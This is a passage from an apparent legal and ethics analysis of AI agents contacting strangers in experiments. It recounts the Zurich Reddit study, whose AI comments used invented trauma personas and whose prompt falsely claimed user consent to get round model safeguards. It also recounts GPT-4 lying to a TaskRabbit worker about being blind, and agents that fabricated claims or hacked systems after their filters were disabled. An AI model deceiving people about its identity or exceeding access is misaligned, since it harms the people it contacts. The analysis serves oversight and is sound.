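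None of the accounts revealed that an AI was writing. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, count 34 accounts, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. Some comments included invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces several, including ones from a supposed male survivor of statutory rape, a "Black man" criticising the Black Lives Matter movement and someone claiming to work at a domestic violence shelter. Another account posed as a trauma counsellor.

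The researchers apparently didn't script these identities. They said they had told the models to avoid "deception and lying about true events", according to NBC Miami's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage*. That instruction may not have ruled out made-up biographies, since a made-up biography isn't obviously a lie about a true event. The researchers' prompt for guessing personal attributes also falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent, which Alpert and Adams interpret as an attempt to get around the models' safety restrictions.

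The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the human figure includes hasty replies, while each AI comment was chosen from 16 drafts. The personalised replies also ranked in the 99th percentile when the researchers compared them with individual users' records. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were still on the forum, which could have skewed the rates. The gap between personalised and generic replies was well within the margin of error, so guessing people's ethnicity and politics, probably the most intrusive step, brought no measurable gain.

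### Advice that bound nobody

The university's ethics committee knew about the plan before the experiment began. In April 2024 it received an application for four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called one of them, which would use AI agents in online forums, "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

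The researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments and didn't tell its members about the experiment while it was running. The committee couldn't have stopped them, because its assessments "are recommendations that are not legally binding", a university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study, and they didn't mention the committee's advice. Prior review isn't a safeguard if the committee can't refuse or change an experiment.

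The forum's moderators add that the researchers had planned to use values-based arguments, then switched to personalised ones without going back to the committee (CMV Mod Team, *META*, 2025). If so, even a binding approval would have been for a different experiment from the one they ran.

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, as a planned "disclosure step". The moderators complained to the university and asked it to oppose publication, apologise, investigate how the committee had handled the study and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The chair of the ethics commission replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning and that the commission would scrutinise such studies more strictly. But the university also called the risks "minimal" and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

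On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Reddit, which says it had already identified most of the accounts, banned them all and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers then apologised, said they had permanently stopped using the data and decided not to publish, so the results for which they had deceived the forum's members never went through peer review. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit is increasing its efforts to verify that users are human.

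### The worker who asked

The best-known case of an AI lying to a stranger without being told to is older. The AI Incident Database's *TaskRabbit worker* dates it to March 2023. Cox's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* reported at the time that researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, were testing OpenAI's GPT-4. ARC Evals' own account, *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much of the work people did.

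GPT-4 couldn't solve CAPTCHAs in this test because it had no way to process images. The researchers prompted it to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They gave it the fake name Mary Brown, a debit card with a $250 balance, and an account on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. They hadn't yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked whatever GPT-4 requested.

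The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 encountered another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. After solving one, the worker asked, apparently half joking, whether "Mary" was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, then claimed to have a vision impairment.

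The worker solved another CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip. By then the puzzle had expired. The researcher ended the test because they didn't want to press the worker any further. ARC Evals' account doesn't mention anyone telling the worker the truth.

GPT-4 came up with the excuse, but the researchers had already supplied the false name, and one of them typed the excuse into the chat. The case is old and provides little evidence of what current agents can do unaided. In 2026, agents deceived strangers without anyone typing for them. In AISI's July test, for instance, one agent invented people to pressure a maintainer.

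### Whose lie is it?

In both the Zurich experiment and the ARC test, a researcher saw the false statements before they reached anyone and let them through, so a human decided to deceive, whoever wrote the words. Willison, the programmer who later criticised the AI Village's emails, credited the Zurich team with at least having reviewed its comments (*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, 2025). But that review didn't protect the forum, because the reviewers were willing to post comments under invented identities.

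Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody reads an agent's messages before it sends them. The researchers can say they neither wrote the lie nor wanted it. But it is reasonable to hold people who set an agent to work responsible for what they had good reason to expect from it. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that she might not have predicted that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or a victim of abuse. That was a fair excuse for a reviewer in 2024, but it would be much weaker today, after the Zurich comments, the AI Village's false emails and the incidents of 2026.

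The set-up can also make lying more likely. A model instructed to win an argument may claim personal experience to be more persuasive, and one given a false name may lie to hide what it is. Researchers who create these conditions can't treat the resulting lies as accidents.

Whether an agent's false statement counts as deception by the researchers should depend on whether they expected that kind of lie and left the agent free to tell it. Counting every false statement would go too far, because models make mistakes that no team can entirely prevent, and a board would then have to treat every experiment that gives an agent an inbox as a deception study. A trial run with volunteers would help show which lies to expect. To judge whether the agent is free to tell them, a board could ask who will read the messages and what will make the researchers stop the agent.

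Some studies test whether an agent will lie. The lies are the data the researchers hope to collect, so a review board should treat such a study as planned deception even though nobody has scripted the lies.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Under the Common Rule, a board may waive or alter consent only if it finds, among other things, that the risk is minimal and that the research could not practicably be done otherwise. Hurst would have checked much the same things in the Zurich study, and would also have asked whether the knowledge gained would justify the lack of consent.

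Hurst, like the American rules, judges whether a study is low-risk by comparing it with daily life. She thinks the invented trauma therapist probably disqualified the study from being low-risk, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. A defender could reply that strangers on Reddit already lie about who they are, much as Burnett and Feamster argued that ordinary web pages already made browsers send unexpected requests. Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, object to measuring risk by what users would face anyway, because social media doesn't affect everyone equally. A made-up story of abuse may affect someone who has been abused far more than it affects most readers.

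When an agent chooses whom to contact and what to write, the board can't review the messages or the list of recipients in advance. It can only judge the range of things the agent might do, and it should assume that some of the people the agent reaches will be vulnerable. The Zurich system was fairly restricted by comparison, because it worked in one forum and replied to people who had asked for counterarguments, and a person checked each comment. An agent that can email anyone may write to people who have asked for nothing. To persuade a board that the risk is minimal, its researchers would probably have to limit what it can do, for example by banning invented identities and keeping it away from subjects such as abuse and illness.

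A study can also damage a community without seriously harming any one member. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a research director at Cornell University, who asked whether r/changemyview could serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) also counts the groups the AI impersonated among those wronged. The Common Rule does not treat a forum or a group as a human subject, so a board that considers only individuals could overlook harm to either.

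### Telling people afterwards

Debriefing means telling people after the experiment what the researchers did and why. Hurst thinks it should happen as soon as possible and that people should be able to withdraw their data. Many researchers seem to skip it, or at least don't report it. Straub and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 30% of papers mention any debriefing.

The Zurich researchers informed the moderators, who told the forum roughly a month later and listed the accounts that were still active. The researchers could also have messaged the people they had replied to, since they knew their usernames, but they couldn't have contacted everyone who had only read the comments. They said their comments had received more than 20,000 upvotes and 137 deltas, which users award when a comment changes their view, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized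 AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. Some of the people who awarded those deltas may have been persuaded partly by invented experiences. Telling them that an experiment took place wouldn't be enough, because they would need to know which stories were false.

If an agent writes only from accounts that the researchers control, its log should list everyone it messaged. ARC's researchers could have told the worker the truth in the same chat. Debriefing becomes much harder if the agent opens its own accounts or if other people repeat what it said. The AI Village's organisers could write to everyone who received the false claim about Heifer International, but they couldn't know who had heard it from a recipient.

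Debriefing also has to happen soon enough to be useful. Anthropic discovered its agent's false tip to the Philadelphia police so late that a detective could already have spent weeks on it. Researchers who rely on debriefing to justify deception therefore need someone to read the agent's messages during the experiment.

The truth can be upsetting too. Someone who confided in an apparent survivor of abuse may feel humiliated to learn that it was software. That distress is a poor reason to withhold the truth, but a board should count it as a harm before it approves the deception.

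### Was the secrecy necessary?

The Zurich researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made their study unfeasible. Their draft makes a reasonable case for a field experiment. Earlier studies often used paid participants who knew they were being observed, which may have changed how they behaved. People defending opinions they posted in a forum they chose are more like the people a real propagandist would try to influence.

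This argument supports hiding which comments came from an AI, at least if the goal is to learn what covert AI accounts can do. It doesn't support posing as a rape survivor, because the researchers could have rejected every comment with an invented biography and still measured how persuasive the rest were.

Secrecy may also matter less than they assumed. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which 955 people each discussed a doubtful belief, such as a conspiracy theory, with GPT-4o. The conversations could weaken belief in conspiracies whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI. Those participants had signed up for a study, so Reddit users might react differently to labelled AI comments. But the next team could try labelled comments first, with a community's agreement, before asking a board to approve unlabelled ones.

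Researchers can also recruit a panel of people who agree to argue without knowing whether their partners are human or AI. Argyle et al. (2025) suggest that language models can act like well-trained confederates (people who secretly work for the experimenter) and vary their arguments while keeping the same tone and style. OpenAI studied persuasion with material from r/changemyview without posting there. Alpert and Adams explain that it recruited testers to evaluate the posts. Such ratings measure how persuasive an argument seems to a tester, not whether it makes someone give up their own view.

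People would behave more naturally if researchers got their general consent in advance. Forum members could agree that some replies to their posts over the next six months might come from an AI. By the time one arrived, they might well have stopped watching for it. People who agree may be less wary of AI than those who refuse, and other readers of the thread wouldn't have agreed to anything, but the people the agent was trying to persuade would have had a choice.

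A team could also ask the platform or the community for permission. Hurst compares the moderators to a school's administration, which researchers must consult before they study the pupils. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them beforehand, and they listed studies in which the forum had taken part. They also said they would have refused this one. An expected refusal can't by itself make consent "impracticable", though the Zurich researchers might take it as proof that they had to work in secret. If it could, researchers would most easily get waivers for the experiments that people most object to.

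When an agent emails charities or hires workers, the researchers usually have no moderator to ask for permission. But many of these experiments don't study concealment, so the agent could say in its first message that it is an AI and that the exchange is part of a test, even if the law doesn't require it. With that disclosure, ARC could still have learned whether GPT-4 was able to hire someone and explain the job. To find out whether GPT-4 would lie when asked if it was a robot, ARC could have had a volunteer ask.

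## What do contact, disclosure and computer-access laws already require?

Researchers who let an agent contact strangers must also obey general laws on phone calls, marketing, automated accounts and hacking, whether or not their study has human subjects. If those laws already prohibited the worst experiments, prior review would be less necessary.

Suppose a US university team builds an agent that phones 200 restaurants in a synthetic voice and emails 200 others to ask whether the kitchen can cook safely for a guest with a nut allergy. The team wants to know how accurately the agent collects the answers, so a review board would probably decide that the study involves no human subjects.

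### Phone calls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 is the strictest US law on contacting people, and it applies to callers whether or not they sell anything. Anyone who calls a mobile phone with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" needs the prior express consent of the person called, except in an emergency. The restriction also covers emergency lines and, with some exceptions, home lines, according to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024).

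In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Callers may still use them in robocalls with consent, so the FCC's press release (2024) overstated the ruling by announcing that it made AI voices in robocalls illegal. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC rules voice cloned robocalls are covered by the TCPA* (2024) notes that only telemarketing calls require written consent. The team couldn't avoid the rule by having a student steer the voice on each call. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC confirms TCPA artificial or prerecorded voice restrictions apply to AI technologies* (2024), the restrictions apply even when a live person controls the voice to make it seem that they are speaking.

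A person who receives illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* describes a customer who claimed $36,000 from his pest-control company for 24 prerecorded calls about renewing inspections.

The Act has no exemption for research calls to mobile phones. But its consent rule doesn't cover ordinary business landlines, so the agent could phone most of the restaurants without asking first. Some small restaurants may list the owner's mobile number, though. If 30 of the 200 numbers were mobiles, the team would risk $15,000 in damages, or $45,000 if it knowingly broke the rule. The team couldn't rely on a court to treat publishing a number for customers as consent to calls from a synthetic voice. The Act would also require the agent to state who was responsible for each call,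 but not to disclose that it is an AI.

Courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin* that district courts must interpret the Act themselves, giving the agency's view only "appropriate respect" (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC's Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*). In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used that freedom to reject the FCC's requirement of written consent for telemarketing calls, because the Act mentions only "prior express consent". In July the Seventh Circuit also departed from the FCC's position, holding that people can't sue over unwanted text messages under the Act's do-not-call provision, which refers to a "telephone call" (National Law Review, *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision*). A Missouri district court relied on the Seventh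 Circuit's ruling within weeks, according to Mondaq's *TCPA Tracker* (2026).

None of these cases concerned AI voices, but the two appeals courts put the words of the Act ahead of the agency's reading, and a computer-generated voice is artificial in any ordinary sense. The team would therefore probably need consent to call mobile phones even if a judge ignores the 2024 ruling. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports a proposed class action in Texas over AI-generated telemarketing, so a court may soon have to decide the point.

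The FCC could also relax the rule. Club for Growth, a conservative political group, has asked it to let political callers use AI voices in calls to mobile phones without consent, subject to call limits and opt-outs. The petition is pending, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), but granting it wouldn't help researchers.

### Emails

The US law on unsolicited email, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, is much more permissive. It covers messages whose main purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. Senders don't need consent, but they must identify themselves accurately, avoid misleading subject lines, mark the message as an advertisement and give a postal address. If a recipient opts out, they must stop within ten business days. The Federal Trade Commission can seek more than $50,000 for each unlawful email, but ordinary recipients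 can't sue.

CAN-SPAM doesn't exempt research, but most researchers don't need an exemption. An email asking about nut allergies isn't advertising, so the team could send all 200 without an opt-out. The false emails that the AI Village's agents sent to charities probably fell outside the Act too, since they offered a free tool. An experimental agent that advertised its own shop would have to comply like any other retailer.

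Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a sender needs an individual's consent before emailing direct marketing, unless the person is already a customer and the message concerns similar products. Each country sets its own penalties and decides how far to protect companies from such emails. In Britain, which kept similar rules, the regulator also counts fundraising as marketing, so an agent that emails strangers asking for donations would normally need their consent. The allergy question would still be lawful, because it isn't marketing.

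The EU's General Data Protection Regulation matters more to researchers because it applies whatever the message is for. An email address that includes a chef's name is personal data. A European university that took the address from a website would need a legal basis for using it, and would have to explain that use to the chef no later than its first message. Researchers can withhold the explanation if giving it would seriously impair their study, provided they protect the person in other ways. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

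### Disclosing that it is an AI

California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California online about the bot's artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. It does not require all bots to identify themselves, though it is often described that way. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law has no penalty of its own, so the state would have to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation.

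The Zurich researchers' comments in the persona of a trauma counsellor would not have broken this law even if every reader had lived in California, because they sold nothing and did not concern an election. GPT-4's claim to have a vision impairment is a closer case, since it was paying the worker it deceived. The law doesn't cover the emails to restaurants because their purpose isn't one it forbids, and it doesn't cover the calls because they aren't online.

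Some newer state laws don't involve elections but still concern commerce. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must say so if the customer clearly asks, and the state can fine it up to $2,500 per violation. A 2025 Maine law bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that would make a reasonable consumer think it was human, unless they disclose that it isn't, and treats a violation as an unfair trade practice. Both laws protect customers from sellers, but in the restaurant experiment the agent acts as the customer and might mislead the seller.

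California lawmakers have recently concentrated on children. *California Opens the Courthouse Door* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes a law signed in September 2026 that lets people sue chatbot operators for actual damages and legal fees. The law is part of a package on social media and companion chatbots, so it does not give a right to sue to a stranger whom an agent emails.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader than any of these. A provider, roughly the organisation that develops an AI system and releases it or puts it to use under its own name, must design the system so that people dealing with it learn that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies whatever the purpose of the conversation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, although amendments that entered into force a few days earlier postponed the Act's main duties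 for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Even so, a European version of the restaurant team might be exempt from Article 50. The Act excludes systems developed and put into service only for scientific research, which could include an agent built for a single experiment. If the team used a commercial agent instead, the duty would fall on the company that made it.

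### Entering other people's systems

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison, or five years if the offender acted for profit, and a victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can sue. The CFAA doesn't exempt research. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy doesn't stop a private company from suing them.

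Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA over its Comet browser, which includes an AI agent that can shop for its user. The agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it didn't want the agent in its store. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that Comet's agent did neither, and in March 2026 a district court barred the agent from customers' accounts.

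The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the court reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that an agent is a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so on the evidence before the court it was the customer who accessed the store, with the agent's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals. They reached the same result under California's anti-hacking law.

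This helps a company whose customers run its agent, but it may hurt researchers. By the same reasoning, a researcher who runs the agent herself is the person who accesses the site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling. But in comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the ruling affects users and whether Amazon could now sue them.

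The judges said their decision didn't settle whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort (the law of civil wrongs), or whether it could be liable if it exercised more control over the agent. They also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service.

Amazon has since relied more on those terms. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) describes both moves as relying on contract law, and reports Amazon's accusation that Perplexity made a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. A researcher who broke a site's terms would be more likely to face a closed account or a claim for damages than prosecution.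 A research purpose is not a defence unless the site's terms include an exception for research.

In September the Ninth Circuit left in place its ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended complaint but let claims about the agent's use on iPhones and iPads proceed, which is not a finding that Perplexity broke the law (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The claim about employees is the most relevant to researchers, because a company can hardly attribute its own staff's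 experiments to a customer.

Liability under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on a person's state of mind. The basic offence, which carries up to two years in prison, is using a computer to seek access that the person knows is unauthorised. Impairing a computer, even recklessly, carries up to ten years, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. The Act has no general exemption for research, but it would be hard to apply to AISI's July test because staff learned of the agents' attacks only afterwards. AISI then cut off all its users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

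### Suing over a test that went wrong

Several plaintiffs want US courts to hold OpenAI responsible for what its agents did during tests. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards," he told reporters, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The complaint covers the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from OpenAI's reports to the state and isn't a count of confirmed attacks. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

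California has sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for public nuisance, which is harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants court orders to stop the conduct and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's argument that the potential harm to outsiders outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A review board would weigh much the same harm and value before the test. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

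A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, had already sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack broke California's anti-hacking law. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* explains that the group bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the incident. OpenAI ran these agents itself, so it can't use Perplexity's defence that a customer did it. But the law applies to people who "knowingly" access a computer or cause access to it, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline. The group responds that OpenAI disabled the filters that block hacking and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. If a court finds that this meets the "knowingly" requirement, researchers who loosen an agent's safeguards will face a much greater risk of liability under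 this law.

Florida's attorney general has asked for something closer to prior review. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026), his suit seeks an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. If granted, the order would not apply to other developers.

### The EU's rules for real-world testing

The AI Act contains the closest existing model of a law that requires approval for live testing. Article 2 excludes systems built only for science, as well as research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. The second exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer may therefore experiment freely in a laboratory but not outside it, much as under an affordance trigger.

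Articles 60 and 61 set the conditions for testing high-risk systems outside the laboratory. The developer must:

- write a testing plan and submit it to the national authority that enforces the Act
- get the authority's approval, which counts as given after 30 days of silence unless national law rules that out
- register the test
- obtain informed consent from the people taking part, after explaining the test's purpose, its length and their right to withdraw
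- ensure that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be reversed and disregarded

A test can last six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the developer must report serious incidents and either fix the problem at once or stop the test. The authority can inspect without warning and can suspend or end the test. The developer is liable for any damage under ordinary law. Police tests don't need consent if asking for it would defeat the test, but they must then not harm the people involved. Approval doesn't replace any ethics review that other laws require.

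Hardly any of the agent experiments described so far would need this approval, even if researchers ran them in the EU. As adopted in 2024, Article 60 applies to systems for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams and border control, when they are tested for their intended purpose, partly to check that they meet the Act's requirements. The App Store experiment, the AI Village and the restaurant calls were not designed to prepare a high-risk product for sale. Luna, the agent that runs a shop for Andon Labs, comes closest because it hires staff. If the company opened the shop in the EU to develop Luna as a recruitment product, it might have to submit a plan. Developers also have less reason to ask for approval for now, because the high-risk requirements that such a test would check don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

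Legislators couldn't extend these rules unchanged to every agent with live access. The Act defines the subjects of a test as the people who participate in it, so a supplier who receives an agent's mistaken order might have no right to be asked for consent, just as under the Common Rule. The reversibility condition was written for systems that score or sort people, where an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant. An agent can't unsend an email, so a strict reading of the condition would forbid agents to write to strangers unless a person approved each message first.

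### Small changes to the restaurant experiment

Under its current plan, the US team can send its emails and call the landlines if it says who is calling, but it needs consent to call the mobiles. The table shows what happens if the team changes one detail of the plan.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| The agent records its calls to restaurants in California | Everyone on a confidential call must consent to the recording, or the team risks $5,000 per violation |
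| The emails advertise a booking app | CAN-SPAM applies, so the team must add an opt-out and a postal address |
| A European university emails named chefs in the EU | It must explain its use of their data by the first message, unless the research exception applies |
| The agent logs in to a booking site that bans agents | The site could sue for breach of contract, and the CFAA risk is unsettled |
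| The emails falsely claim that a diner got food poisoning | CAN-SPAM and the bot law still don't apply, though a restaurant might sue for defamation |

The false complaint, which repeats the professor's old experiment with an agent doing the writing, is by far the most harmful of these changes. The contact laws treat it no more strictly than the question about nuts, because it doesn't sell anything. A defamation suit might compensate a restaurant later, but it wouldn't help a cook who lost shifts while the manager investigated. A university lawyer checking the plan against these statutes would tell the team to remove the mobile numbers and could then approve the rest.

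## Can research agents adopt the identification and opt-out norms of internet scanning?

US contact laws would let the restaurant team email 200 strangers without saying that an AI agent wrote the messages. Researchers who scan the internet have also long contacted strangers, by sending unrequested traffic to billions of addresses. Their voluntary norms call for them to identify themselves, explain what they are doing and stop when someone asks. If research agents could follow the same norms, a review board might not need to examine every experiment with live access.

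### How a scan works

IPv4, the older but still widely used internet address system, has about four billion addresses. To find out which ones offer a certain service, such as a secure website, a scanner sends each address a probe, a tiny packet of data requesting a connection. Most probes get no reply. If a device accepts, the scanner records the reply and closes the connection.

Scanning every public internet address used to take weeks or many machines. In *ZMap*, Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) presented a free tool that scans them all from one ordinary server in under 45 minutes. They used it to find 3.4 million devices with known security flaws in a single networking feature. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) counted 307 research papers based directly on the tool's data.

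The 2013 team thought it impossible to ask so many owners for permission, so it tried to keep the burden small and let people refuse further probes. In a basic scan, each address received one 40-byte packet. The tool probed addresses in random order, so even at full speed a block of 256 neighbouring addresses received a packet only about every ten seconds. Anyone who looked up the source of a probe found a name beginning with "researchscan" and a web page that explained the scan and gave a contact address. The team also warned the university's IT staff, who might receive complaints.

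Durumeric and colleagues ran about 200 scans over a year and heard from 145 recipients. Most reported a possible infection on the team's machines or politely asked to be left out. The team excluded the networks of 91 organisations and individuals, a total of 3.75 million addresses, or 0.11% of all public addresses. Two internet providers accounted for about half of those excluded. Fifteen replies were hostile and threatened legal action or a cyberattack, and in two cases someone did flood the university's network with traffic.

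These figures suggest that the probes rarely bothered anyone enough to complain. They don't show that the other owners agreed to be probed, since most probably never noticed.

The team's precautions also covered only the burden of the probes, not what the results might reveal. In one test, the team located 79 to 86% of Tor's bridges, unlisted entry points to the anonymity network that help people get round censorship. A censor could use the same method to find and block them, even if it took the same precautions.

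### How many scanners follow the norms

The ZMap team still considers the 2013 practices sound in its retrospective, but doesn't treat them as requirements. The best figures on compliance come from *Please Stop Knocking on My Door* (Kasama, Endo and colleagues, 2025), which analysed traffic to unused addresses, where nearly everything that arrives is unsolicited. The study identified 46 scanning organisations. Nearly 70% of the scanners that appeared to be doing surveys did not reveal who they were, and about half of those that could be identified had no effective way to opt out. Together, these figures imply that only about 15% of survey scanners both identified themselves and offered a working opt-out.

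University researchers are probably not the main offenders. According to Durumeric and colleagues, none of the 100 networks that send the most ZMap traffic belongs to a university, and most of the traffic comes from security companies and cloud providers. Criminals also use ZMap. An academic norm can therefore improve how academics behave without much reducing the unexplained traffic that network owners see.

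Openness can also make a scanner easier to block. ZMap originally put the same number, 54321, in a field of every packet so that recipients could recognise its probes. Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues (2024), in *Have you SYN me?*, found that scanning organisations had stopped using the version with this marker. But organisations that publicise their scanning sent almost a third of the packets in the study's data, from only 0.16% of the sources. A network owner who wants less scanning traffic would therefore benefit from being able to opt out of scans by those few organisations.

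### A label for each probe

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published a more uniform way to label probes. *Attribution of Internet Probes* (RFC 9511), by Vyncke, Donnet and Iurman, suggests that researchers put a short file named probing.txt at a fixed location on the machine that sends the probes. The file describes the measurement and says whom to contact. Recipients can find it from the probe's source address. Researchers can also put a link to the file, an email address or a phone number inside the probe itself. The document is advisory and does not set a binding standard.

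The file doesn't help if the recipient can't trace the sending address to the researchers, as happens when many machines share one address. A link inside the probe avoids this problem but may change the result, because some networks discard packets that carry unexpected data.

Anyone can also write a false label. An attacker could name an innocent laboratory, which would receive the complaints. Vyncke and colleagues therefore tell recipients to ignore any label they can't confirm. Agents can also falsely identify themselves without an attacker's help, as Trajectory Labs' agents did when they posed as Epoch AI employees.

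### The seven practices, applied to agents

The 2013 paper recommends seven practices. The table gives a possible version of each for a team that runs an agent.

| Practice for scanning | Version for an agent |
|---|---|
| Coordinate with local network administrators | Tell the university's IT staff and switchboard, so that a complaint reaches someone who can stop the agent |
| Check that the scan won't overload the local network | Check that the agent won't use up services the team shares with others |
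| Signal on web pages and in address records that the scan is benign | Declare the agent in every web request and message |
| Explain the purpose and scope in all communications | Link to a page that says what the agent may do, who runs it and when the test ends |
| Offer a simple opt-out and honour it promptly | Have a person read replies, and block further contact outside the agent's control |
| Scan no more than the research needs | Contact the smallest sufficient number of people and sites |
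| Spread traffic over time or over source addresses | Limit messages per day and requests per site, but keep to one identity |

As the last row shows, spreading traffic over many sources is considerate in scanning but can be harmful when an agent messages people. For its largest survey, the 2013 team slowed each scan to 12 hours and sent the probes from 64 addresses to avoid setting off alarms. An agent that spread its messages over 64 accounts would look like 64 people. The Zurich researchers' many accounts likewise made their Reddit experiment harder to notice.

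The smallest number that suffices depends on the question. If the restaurant team wants to know how often its agent records an answer correctly, 200 answers would give a margin of error of at most about seven percentage points. Fifty would give at most about fourteen, which may be enough for a first study. To learn whether an agent can invent an endorsement, as the AI Village's agents did with Heifer International, a team needs to see it happen only once and could then stop the agent.

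Rate limits matter more for agents than for probes, because an agent may concentrate on one target. Trajectory's agents sent more than three requests a second to a single address on Epoch's site. A limit on messages also gives the team time to act on one person's complaint before the agent contacts more people. If an agent writes to five charities and then waits two days, the team can read the replies before the agent writes to a sixth.

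### Who keeps the exclusion list?

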